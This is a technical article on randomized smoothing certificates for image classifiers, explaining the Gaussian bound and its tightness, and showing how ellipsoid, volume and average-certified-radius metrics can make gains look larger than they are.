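# Measuring and fairly comparing gains from refined randomized smoothing certificates

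## The standard Gaussian certificate and the ways to exceed it

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can overturn it. Since 2019, researchers have published many ways to make this radius larger.

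Such a guarantee is meant to protect against adversarial perturbations, which are deliberately chosen changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier return the wrong class. Many defences are empirical. They train a network to withstand known attacks, and quite often a new attack then breaks it. A certified defence comes with a proof instead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) supplied the proof that later work on smoothing uses as its baseline. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

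### Two classifiers and a radius

The base classifier f is any function from inputs to classes, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ lands on every coordinate of the input. The noise level σ is the same for every input. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns this winning class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at x and at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than

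R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. So if f returns the winning class on 84% of noisy copies, the radius is roughly σ. If it does so on barely half of them, the radius is close to zero.

"Shorter" refers to the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ. The certified region, the set of perturbations that provably do not change the prediction, is then a ball. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by its full range of 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

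Lengths in this sense depend on image size. Cohen and colleagues show how to turn a smoothed classifier for small images into one for images of twice the height and width by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels and doubling the noise. The new classifier makes the same predictions on corresponding images, but its certified radius is twice as large, so radii are comparable only at the same input size.

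The formula holds for any f, whatever its architecture or training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the black-box property of smoothing, meaning that once the noise and the set of perturbations are fixed, the certificate depends only on the probability.

### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure estimates it by sampling:

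1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of the input, usually 100, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw N fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the number k on which f returns the guessed class. N is the sample budget.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from k and N, with a failure probability α that is usually 0.001. Call this bound p_low.
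4. If p_low is above one half, return the guessed class with the radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh samples so that the choice of class does not bias the estimate of its probability. A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee. The wrong class will usually have a probability below one half, in which case the procedure will almost always abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works directly with the binomial distribution, without a normal approximation. For k ≥ 1, p_low is the success probability at which N trials produce k or more successes with probability α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes p_low as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1, the form most software uses. Step 4 treats all probability outside the winning class as if it belonged to one rival,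 although Cohen and colleagues also give a form of the radius with a separate bound for the runner-up.

If σ = 0.5, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and f returns the guessed class on 99,000 of the noisy copies, the raw share is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, using the raw share would give a radius of 1.163. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.9890, with a normal quantile of 2.290, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius to 1.145, a drop of less than 2%.

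If all 100,000 votes had gone the same way, p_low would have been α^(1/N), about 0.99993, and the radius would have been about 1.9. No input can get a larger certified radius with these settings, however robust g is around it. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives this maximum as about 3.8σ.

Three qualifications belong to the guarantee itself:

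- It is probabilistic. For each input, the chance that the procedure returns a false radius is at most α, where the chance is over the random draws of noise.
- It concerns g, which is an idealised classifier with infinitely many votes. A deployed system has to approximate g with another round of sampling, and that round can also abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to bring the vote close to even and force abstentions at a high rate.
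- The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed an example in which the usual procedure on a computer certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example sits at distance 0.8. They also supply a corrected procedure. On the image classifiers they tested it gave almost the same certificates as the ordinary one, so for comparing published numbers the problem looks minor.

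### From one input to a test set

Papers report certificates over a whole test set, mostly with two statistics. Certified accuracy at radius R is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. An abstention counts as a failure. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following percentages on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a separately trained base classifier for each noise level:

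| Noise level | R = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. The abrupt zeros appear because the finite number of samples limits the certified radius to 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, so no input can be certified at radius 1.0, even if f classifies every noisy copy of it correctly.

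These are "approximate" certified accuracies because each certificate has a chance of up to α of being false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction but, like most later authors, leave it out of their reported accuracies. For their ImageNet result of 49% at radius 0.5, measured on 500 images, the correction gives a lower limit of about 48% with 99.9% confidence.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. *MACER* (2020) notes that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it can be estimated from the table. Joining the σ = 0.50 entries with straight lines gives an area of about 0.51 up to radius 1.5.

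### Why the bound is tight

For smoothing with Gaussian noise, the formula is the best possible if p_A is the only thing known about f. The argument considers the worst classifier consistent with that knowledge.

For a fixed perturbation δ, noisy copies of the original input x follow a Gaussian centred at x, and noisy copies of the perturbed input follow the same Gaussian shifted to x + δ. The certificate must guarantee that f returns the winning class A with probability above 1/2 under the second Gaussian, but we know only that f returns A with probability p_A under the first. The certificate must therefore cover the worst case, in which the region where f returns A has probability p_A under the first Gaussian and the lowest possible probability under the second.

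The opponent should fill region A with points that are likely under the first Gaussian and unlikely under the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, confirms that this is optimal: rank all points by the ratio of the second density to the first, and put points into A from the lowest ratio upwards until their total probability under the first Gaussian reaches p_A. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centre, the logarithm of this ratio rises linearly in the direction of δ and does not vary in any other direction. The worst region A is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, a half-space. The boundary lies at distance σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise by δ brings it closer to the boundary, and the share of votes for A falls to

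Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the worked example, with p_A at its lower bound of 0.9890, a half-space classifier would still give A about 90% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.5 towards the boundary. The share falls to 61% at length 1.0, 50% at 1.145, and 46% at 1.2, where the prediction has flipped.

That half-space is a possible base classifier with the observed p_A, and for any δ longer than R, a similar half-space fails at x + δ. So no valid argument from p_A alone can certify a larger ball, or any other region that contains the ball and extends beyond it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that the Neyman–Pearson certificate is the tightest available to methods that use only this probability.

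According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Lecuyer and colleagues first derived a loose radius from differential privacy. Li and colleagues (a different Li) then derived a better but still loose one from Rényi divergence, and Cohen and colleagues derived the optimal one. Salman and colleagues later reached the same optimal radius by showing that Φ⁻¹(p_A) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

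The proof compares the probability of one fixed event under two Gaussians of the same shape, and these conditions are easy to violate. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) stresses that the predictions at x and x + δ must come from the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote. A class may win a large majority of the remaining copies even though a noisy copy has only a 0.09 probability of being both retained and assigned that class. Using the class's share of the remaining copies as p_A in the formula can give a radius within which the prediction changes.

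Tightness in this sense concerns the worst-case f, and the true radius for a given f may be far larger. If f is a linear two-class classifier, R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier on the real line that returns one class between −t and t and the other class everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.53, the outer class receives about 60% of the votes at zero and at least that share everywhere else, so no perturbation changes the prediction of g, yet the formula certifies a radius of only 0.25. Widening the inner interval until the vote at zero is nearly even brings the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero, while the true radius stays infinite.

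*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines this gap as a certificate's underestimation, which is how far it falls short of the "perfect" certificate that someone with complete knowledge of f could issue.

### Five sources of a larger number

A refined certificate is any certificate that exceeds the standard Gaussian bound, by whatever route. The tightness result restricts the routes. With Gaussian noise of a given σ and nothing known about f except p_A, the certified region is the ball of radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) and nobody can prove more. A larger number has to come from a change to that set-up, to the sampling that estimates p_A, or to what the number is supposed to guarantee. That leaves five sources:

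- More information about the same classifier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, also measure how steeply p_A changes at x, which rules out the half-space whenever the slope is gentler than a half-space would produce.
- A different noise, and hence a different classifier. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, add noise to a random subset of an image's pixels and leave the rest clean, in order to certify against attackers who can alter only some of the pixels.
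- A different region shape. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, give each coordinate its own noise scale and certify an ellipsoid, which they summarise by a proxy radius, the radius of the ball of equal volume.
- More samples. In an example by Sun and colleagues with σ = 1, a classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every input has an ACR of 0.544 when N is 50 and 0.756 when N is 100.
- A weaker claim. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods which choose σ separately for each input lacked a proof, so that their certificates were unjustified.

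A gain means something different in each case. Extra information and extra samples leave g unchanged and bring the provable radius closer to the true one. A new noise distribution changes g, so its accuracy and true robustness may each rise or fall. Even changing σ has this effect. On CIFAR-10, going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.50 raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 0 to 22% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 77% to 66%. When the region changes shape, one number can no longer describe it fully, and a region with a larger volume may give less protection in some directions. With a weaker claim, the certificate may not be sound, meaning true (up to α) of the classifier that would actually classify the perturbed input.

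Better training can increase the certified radius, but it does not improve on the standard certificate. A base classifier that is more accurate on noisy inputs has a higher p_A, so the standard formula gives a larger radius. If a paper introduces a new certificate and a new network together, its reported gain combines both effects, and the certificate may account for little of it.

The sources of gain also often occur together, partly for a mathematical reason. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, p_A alone can certify only a ball, so certifying an ellipsoid that contains the standard ball requires different noise or additional information. Eiras and colleagues change the noise, change the shape of the region, and choose new noise scales for every test input. Attributing a gain to any one of these changes requires a matched comparison, in which two certificates differ in only one stated respect.

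## Comparing ellipsoids with balls

Two balls can easily be ranked by their radii, but an ellipsoid is harder to rank against a ball because it is often longer in some directions and shorter in others. Papers on ellipsoid certificates measure the size of the same region in two ways, and one result can be a hundred times the other even for images as small as those in CIFAR-10.

### How unequal noise certifies an ellipsoid

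Suppose coordinate i of the input receives Gaussian noise with its own standard deviation σ_i. Let p_A be the top-class probability under this noise, and let r = Φ⁻¹(p_A). The smoothed classifier then keeps its prediction for every perturbation δ with

(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² < r².

This region is an ellipsoid whose semi-axis along coordinate i has length rσ_i, so it allows larger perturbations in coordinates that receive more noise. When every σ_i equals σ, the ellipsoid is the standard ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

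*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, whose method is called UCAN, proves this by a change of units. If each coordinate is measured in multiples of its own σ_i, the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the network, preceded by a conversion back to ordinary pixel values, is just another base classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues accepts any base classifier, so it certifies a ball of radius r in the new units. Converting back stretches the ball by a factor of σ_i along each axis, which gives an ellipsoid. The ball's optimality also carries over, so nobody can use p_A alone to certify a region that contains this ellipsoid and extends beyond it.

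Eiras and colleagues had derived the same region with a different proof. They bound how fast Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can change per unit of rescaled distance, and they credit two papers from 2020 with similar results by longer proofs. For Gaussian noise, the formula from Eiras and colleagues is identical to the one in the UCAN paper, so the choice of proof cannot explain any difference in measured results. The UCAN paper nevertheless describes bounds of this kind as typically looser than its own.

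The axes of the ellipsoid need not line up with the coordinate axes. Noise correlated between coordinates certifies a tilted ellipsoid, and according to *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, an earlier method, RANCER, does this. The approach is hard to scale because an ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so a full matrix of noise parameters would have about 23 billion entries. Both UCAN and ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, therefore keep the noise independent between coordinates.

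### Containment, enclosed radius and proxy radius

Take an ellipsoid with semi-axes rσ₁, …, rσₙ. There are three ways to compare it with another certified region around the same input.

- Containment. Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region is a strict superset of the other's and both smoothed classifiers return the same class at the input. An ellipsoid contains a ball of radius R exactly when its shortest semi-axis is at least R. It contains another ellipsoid with the same axis directions exactly when each of its semi-axes is at least as long as the corresponding one.
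- Enclosed radius, r · min σ_i. This is the length of the shortest semi-axis and hence the radius of the largest ball that fits inside.
- Proxy radius, r · (σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σₙ)^(1/n). This is the geometric mean of the semi-axes.

The proxy radius is the radius of the ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid. A ball of radius R in n dimensions has volume c_n Rⁿ, where c_n = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) depends only on the dimension (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial). Stretching a ball of radius r along its axes by factors σ₁, …, σₙ multiplies its volume by their product, so the ellipsoid has volume c_n rⁿ σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σₙ. Setting the two volumes equal and taking the n-th root gives the proxy radius R = r(σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σₙ)^(1/n).

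*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* acknowledges in a footnote that UCAN's "Alternative Lebesgue Measure" (ALM) is the same quantity as the proxy radius, so results in either are in the same unit.

For a two-dimensional example, let σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.84, so r is about 1. The ellipse has semi-axes 0.25 and 1. Its enclosed radius is 0.25 and its proxy radius is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5. It contains every ball of radius up to 0.25 and fits inside every ball of radius 1 or more. A ball of radius 0.5 has the same area as the ellipse, but neither contains the other, so containment cannot rank them.

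The proxy radius is never smaller than the enclosed radius, because a geometric mean is at least as large as its smallest term. The two are equal only for a ball. Comparing an ellipsoid's proxy radius with a ball's radius therefore favours the ellipsoid by using the larger of its two radii.

### The ℓ1 version

The same three comparisons exist for certificates in the ℓ1 norm, which measures a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates. Here the noise on coordinate i is uniform between −λ_i and λ_i. Moving the input by δ_i along that coordinate pushes at most a share |δ_i|/(2λ_i) of the noisy copies out of the region they occupied before, so the vote for the winning class falls by at most the sum of these shares. It stays above one half as long as

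|δ₁|/λ₁ + |δ₂|/λ₂ + … + |δₙ|/λₙ < 2p_A − 1.

An ordinary ℓ1 ball is a diamond in two dimensions and a cross-polytope in higher ones. The region above is a diamond with unequal diagonals, which Eiras and colleagues call a generalized cross-polytope. Here r now stands for 2p_A − 1. The region's volume is (2r)ⁿ λ₁λ₂ ⋯ λₙ / n!, its enclosed radius is r · min λ_i, and its proxy radius is r times the geometric mean of the λ_i. If λ₁ = 0.25, λ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, r is 0.8, the enclosed ℓ1 radius is 0.2 and the proxy radius is 0.4.

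Proxy radii from different norms are not comparable because the n-th root removes a constant that depends on the norm. In high dimensions, this constant differs greatly between norms. At n = 3,072, an ℓ2 ball has about 10⁴⁹⁹¹ times the volume of an ℓ1 ball of the same radius.

### What happens in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 3,072 coordinates. The next table shows the results of changing the axes of a ball of radius 1 in this space. The "median direction" column gives the median distance from the centre to the surface over randomly drawn directions.

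| Change to the unit ball | Enclosed radius | Median direction | Proxy radius | Volume, relative to the ball | Containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One axis 100 times shorter | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.9985 | 0.01 | lies inside the ball |
| Every axis 1% longer | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2 × 10¹³ | contains the ball |
| One axis 100 times shorter, all others 1% longer | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.008 | 2 × 10¹¹ | neither |
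| Half the axes doubled, half of them halved | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| One axis 1% shorter, all others doubled | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10⁹²⁴ | neither |

In the first row, the enclosed radius falls by 99% and the proxy radius by 0.15%. The volume falls by a factor of 100, but the proxy radius scales with the 3,072nd root of the volume, and the 3,072nd root of 100 is about 1.0015. A single axis has a weight of 1/3,072 in the geometric mean, however short it becomes.

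A single bad axis among thousands matters even to an attacker who does not aim at it, because a random direction has a component along every axis. That component is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, with a median of 0.012. Both values exceed the short semi-axis of 0.01, so moving a full unit in such a direction would leave the ellipsoid. The surface is 0.63 from the center in the median direction and closer than 0.32 in one direction in ten.

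In the second row, by contrast, lengthening every axis by 1% multiplies the volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³. One region can therefore have trillions of times the volume of another even when their radii differ by too little to show after rounding in most published tables.

Both effects follow from how volume adds up over directions. The volume of the region equals the volume of the unit ball times the average of t(u)ⁿ over all directions u, where t(u) is the distance from the centre to the surface in direction u. Because of the n-th power, a direction in which the region extends 1% further gets 2 × 10¹³ times the weight. Volume therefore depends almost entirely on the directions in which the region extends furthest. In the first row, about 95% of the remaining volume lies in the 1.6% of directions that are nearly perpendicular to the shortened axis, where the region still extends almost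 a full unit.

In the fourth row, doubling half of the axes and halving the rest leaves the volume unchanged, so the proxy radius is still 1. But the distance to the surface falls to about 0.69 in practically every direction, varying by only about 0.01 between random directions. A random perturbation of length 0.8 would almost certainly land outside the ellipsoid, so the proxy radius does not describe typical directions either. A point drawn uniformly from inside the ellipsoid lies about 1.46 from the centre, in one of the rare directions in which the region is long.

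### The argument for volume

Eiras and colleagues object to balls because the distance to the nearest decision boundary limits a ball's radius in every direction. Neural networks have irregular boundaries, and earlier research they cite found that often only a few directions within a small ball lead to a different class. A ball limited by the nearest boundary leaves out a large region where the prediction is just as safe.

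They illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem in which a circular boundary separates two classes. The best ellipse is nearly a circle for a test point that the boundary curves around, but it is considerably larger than the best circle for a point with the boundary mostly to one side. They then look at a CIFAR-10 image, using the directions in which the network's confidence curves most and least. An ellipsoid is little better than the ball in the plane of the two most curved directions, but it extends much further in the plane of the most and least curved directions. They also show pairs of images that look the same to a person, where the altered image lies outside the best certified ball but inside the ellipsoid.

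This is a fair argument for certifying ellipsoids. If the ellipsoid contains the ball, it covers everything the ball covers and also some harmless changes that the ball misses. For each input, Eiras and colleagues pose the problem of maximising the proxy radius while keeping the enclosed radius at least as large as that of the best ball found with a single noise level. A solution would contain that ball, so it would be at least as good against every attacker.

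In practice they solve an easier problem, which rewards a larger enclosed radius and requires each noise scale to be no smaller than the single level. That requirement does not guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the ball. More noise can lower p_A and therefore r, so the shortest semi-axis can shrink even when every σ_i has grown. Containment has to be checked for each input.

The argument for volume as a score is weaker, because volume rewards extra safe region but barely penalizes a lost direction. In the third row of the table, a region has 10¹¹ times the volume of the ball but only a hundredth of its enclosed radius. The proxy radius does have two advantages: it ranks every pair of regions, and it equals the ordinary radius for a ball.

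### Which attacker each measure describes

The usual attacker in this literature may choose any perturbation up to a given ℓ2 length. Against this attacker, an ellipsoid guarantees robustness exactly up to its enclosed radius, which is the length of its shortest semi-axis. An attacker allowed to move further can leave the certified region along that axis, however long the other 3,071 axes are. The prediction may stay the same outside the region, but it is no longer guaranteed. Eiras and colleagues therefore use the enclosed radius when they report ℓ2 results, as does *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*.

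The shortest axes are also likely to fall on important pixels. One of UCAN's noise patterns increases the noise from the centre of the image to the border, on the grounds that the centre usually holds the most important visual information. This helps the network recognise noisy copies, but the certificate then allows the least change at the centre, where a change is most likely to matter. When the noise was fixed for a whole dataset, UCAN gained far more in the proxy radius than in the enclosed radius.

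The full ellipsoid suits an attacker with unequal budgets, who can change some coordinates more easily than others. Such budgets might be known in advance if sensor readings come in different units, or if an attacker can alter the background of a scene but hardly the object. The test is then whether the certified region contains every perturbation available to that attacker, and a large volume is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The budgets have to come from the application, because a σ_i chosen to enlarge the certified region carries no information about what an attacker can do.

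The proxy radius summarizes the size of a certified region, which is useful for measuring how much of the space around an input a certificate covers. It does not correspond to any attacker, since it does not bound the worst case, and the example with doubled and halved axes shows that it does not describe random perturbations either. The UCAN paper likewise calls ALM an auxiliary metric and not a formal guarantee. However, the formula in its experimental section for certified accuracy at a given ALM requires the prediction to hold for every perturbation whose norm is at most the ALM. The theorem does not support this for an ellipsoid, because a ball of that radius extends beyond the region along every shorter axis. "Certified accuracy at ALM 1.0" can only mean the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a region at least as large as a unit ball.

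Containment avoids these problems because a region that contains another is at least as good against any attacker. It also implies a larger volume and an enclosed radius that is no smaller. But it seldom applies. It can rank a ball and an ellipsoid only if the ball's radius is at most the shortest semi-axis or at least the longest. In the last row of the table, one semi-axis is 1% shorter than the ball's radius and all the others are twice as long, so neither region contains the other. Two ellipsoids with different noise patterns usually can't be ranked either, because each is longer in some direction.

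A common experimental design makes this outcome hard to avoid. To compare UCAN's fixed patterns with ordinary noise of standard deviation 1, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* rescales each pattern so that its average σ_i is about 1. Some σ_i are then below 1 and others above. If p_A is the same for both kinds of noise, neither region can contain the other. For the ellipsoid to contain the ball, the new noise pattern has to raise p_A enough to make up for the smallest σ_i. Suppose the ball has p_A = 0.84, which gives it a radius of about 1. If the smallest σ_i is 0.5, the ellipsoid needs r = 2, which means p_A = 0.977. If the smallest σ_i is 0.25, it needs r = 4, but the usual 100,000 samples limit r to about 3.8.

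Most comparisons with an ℓ2 ball therefore have to rely on the enclosed radius. If it is at least the ball's radius, the ellipsoid contains the ball. If it is smaller, it measures how much of the ℓ2 guarantee remains. The proxy radius can be reported beside it as a separate result.

### Boxes, cylinders and hundreds of orders of magnitude

Volume was used in robustness certification before it was applied to smoothing. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) gave each input feature its own permitted change ε_j and looked for the largest box within which a network's answer is provably constant. They maximized the product of the ε_j, which plays the same role in the box's volume as the product of the σ_i does in an ellipsoid's. Their method computes guaranteed ranges for the network's outputs from its weights, without random noise. The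 usual uniform bound is the special case where all ε_j are equal, so the best non-uniform box is always at least as large in volume as the best uniform one.

Liu and colleagues wanted the boxes partly to study decision boundaries. The relative sizes of the ε_j indicate which features a network relies on, since robust features should tolerate larger changes. Volume suits this purpose better than it suits comparing defences, because the aim is to describe the shape of the safe region and no attacker is involved.

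The largest volume gains come from a method whose certified regions are not ellipsoids. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) project each image onto the leading principal components of the training images, which are the directions in which those images vary most. For CIFAR-10, they keep the first 450. They then add noise within this smaller space, reconstruct an image and classify it. A perturbation that lies entirely in the 2,622 discarded directions has no effect on the prediction, because the projection removes it.

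The certified region is therefore a cylinder: a ball of radius R in the 450 retained directions, extended without limit in all the others. One can think of it as an ellipsoid with 2,622 infinitely long axes. Its volume is infinite, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part within the cube of possible images, and since even that is hard to compute they prove a lower bound for it. They report these medians over correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, to which the last column adds the radius of a ball with the same volume:

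| Method | Accuracy without attack | Median volume | Equivalent radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.51 |
| ANCER ellipsoids | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 0.73 |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.24 |

The ellipsoids are an optimistic baseline because they were computed without the step needed to make them sound certificates. Projected smoothing certifies a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoids do, and 1,202 orders of magnitude larger than standard smoothing does. These gains correspond to factors of 1.7 and about 2.5 in equivalent radius, which are still large but easier to judge. For scale, the entire cube of possible images has an equivalent radius of only 13.4.

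The cylinder's enclosed radius is R, the radius of the ball in the retained directions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that this is about the same as for standard smoothing, so the method gains almost nothing against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. They attribute the additional volume to the cylinder's extension into the discarded directions.

Their volume figure also hardly depends on how robust the network is. The lower bound on volume first rises with R and then falls, so they use whichever radius up to R makes it largest. For 450 components out of 3,072, that radius is never more than 0.073, and for the images they describe as typical it is about 0.015. Two images with certified radii of 0.1 and 1.0 can therefore have the same reported volume, although the true volume of the second region is larger.

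The cylinder does offer protection in specific directions, and Pfrommer and colleagues have evidence for this that does not rely on volume. They attacked an ordinary network, trained with noise, using only perturbations in the directions of low variance. This attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one if it was allowed to change each pixel about four times as much. They also tested both kinds of smoothed classifier with perturbations perpendicular to the retained directions. As the permitted change grew from 8 to 32 grey levels, the accuracy of standard smoothing fell from 76% to 59%, while projected smoothing stayed at 79%.

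The advantage shrinks when the attacker can also use the retained directions. With changes of 8 grey levels and a component of length up to 1.0 in the retained directions, the accuracies were 34% and 35%. An attacker who could choose any direction would use the retained ones, because the certified radius there is no larger than before.

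## Summarising certificates over a test set

The curve of certified accuracy against radius doesn't show which input has which radius, and the ACR doesn't show whether many inputs have modest radii or a few have very large ones.

People usually want a single number because curves cross. *MACER*, the paper that introduced the ACR, notes that two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, its training method certified 81%, 71%, 59% and 43% of images at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains on adversarial examples, certified 74%, 67%, 57% and 47%. MACER has the higher ACR, 0.556 compared with 0.538, but SmoothAdv is the better choice for anyone who needs a radius of 0.75. The ACR is the area under the curve, so it weights a percentage point of certified accuracy equally at every radius, which few applications would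 justify.

The ranking of the two training methods also changed between evaluations. When Sun and colleagues evaluated both in 2025, SmoothAdv had the higher ACR at all three noise levels, for example 0.544 against 0.529 at σ = 0.25.

### A constant classifier with an arbitrarily large ACR

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem about a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. For every target M and every failure probability α, there is a sample budget N at which such a classifier has an ACR above M, with confidence of at least 1 − α. The proof picks the most common class, which makes up at least 1/K of the test set if there are K classes. On those inputs every noisy copy receives the right answer, so the lower confidence bound on p_A is α^(1/N), and

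ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

These radii are valid, since a constant classifier never changes its prediction and its true radius is therefore infinite. But in the ACR, unlimited robustness on one class can make up for getting every other class wrong.

However, the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, a constant classifier has an ACR of only 0.38. It would need about 150 million samples per input to reach 0.534, the value that Sun and colleagues measured for a network trained simply on noisy images. With ten classes and ordinary sample counts, experiments do not come near the limit described by the theorem.

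The problem does occur with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input, on a balanced two-class test set with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The table adds the confidence bounds used for their figures and a last row for the standard budget.

| N | Constant: p_low on the correct half | Constant: ACR | p_A = 0.9: p_low | p_A = 0.9: ACR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
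| 50 | 0.871 | **0.565** | 0.707 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.750 | 0.775 | **0.756** |
| 200 | 0.966 | **0.913** | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | **1.906** | 0.897 | 1.265 |

The order of the two classifiers by ACR changes twice. Going from 50 to 100 samples considerably tightens the bound on p_A = 0.9 and adds 0.212 to the second classifier's ACR, compared with 0.185 for the constant classifier. Going from 100 to 200 adds 0.153 for the second classifier and 0.163 for the constant one. After that, the second classifier's ACR approaches its limit of Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, while the constant classifier's ACR is limited only by N.

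The two classifiers have nearly the same average certified radius but very different certified accuracy curves. With 200 samples, the second classifier certifies every input at all radii up to 0.909 and none at larger radii. The constant classifier certifies half of the inputs up to 1.826. The curves are 50 percentage points apart at every radius up to 1.826, but the areas under them differ by only 0.004.

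Certified accuracy at a large radius has a milder form of the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier gets 10% at every radius up to 3.8σ, while the network trained on noisy images at σ = 1 gets only 9.2% at radius 1.75 and 2.3% at radius 2.5. A classifier that always predicts the majority class is correct and certified on every input of that class, which could be most of an unbalanced test set. This weakens the defence of certified accuracy in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which argues that predicting the majority class cannot score well unless the predictions are also correct and certified. The share of the largest class is therefore a useful baseline for any certified accuracy curve.

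### Why easy inputs dominate the average

The inverse normal function becomes very steep near 1. The slope of the certified radius with respect to p_A is

dR/dp_A = σ √(2π) exp(R² / 2σ²),

which is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9, 38σ at 0.99, 297σ at 0.999 and 2,500σ at 0.9999. Sun and colleagues calculate that, with 100,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. That is as much as an input would gain by going from a p_A of 0 to one of 0.76. They also describe the slope as close to zero near p_A = 0.5, which is not quite right, since it is zero only below one half, where the standard procedure certifies nothing. The contrast between easy and hard inputs is still more than a hundredfold.

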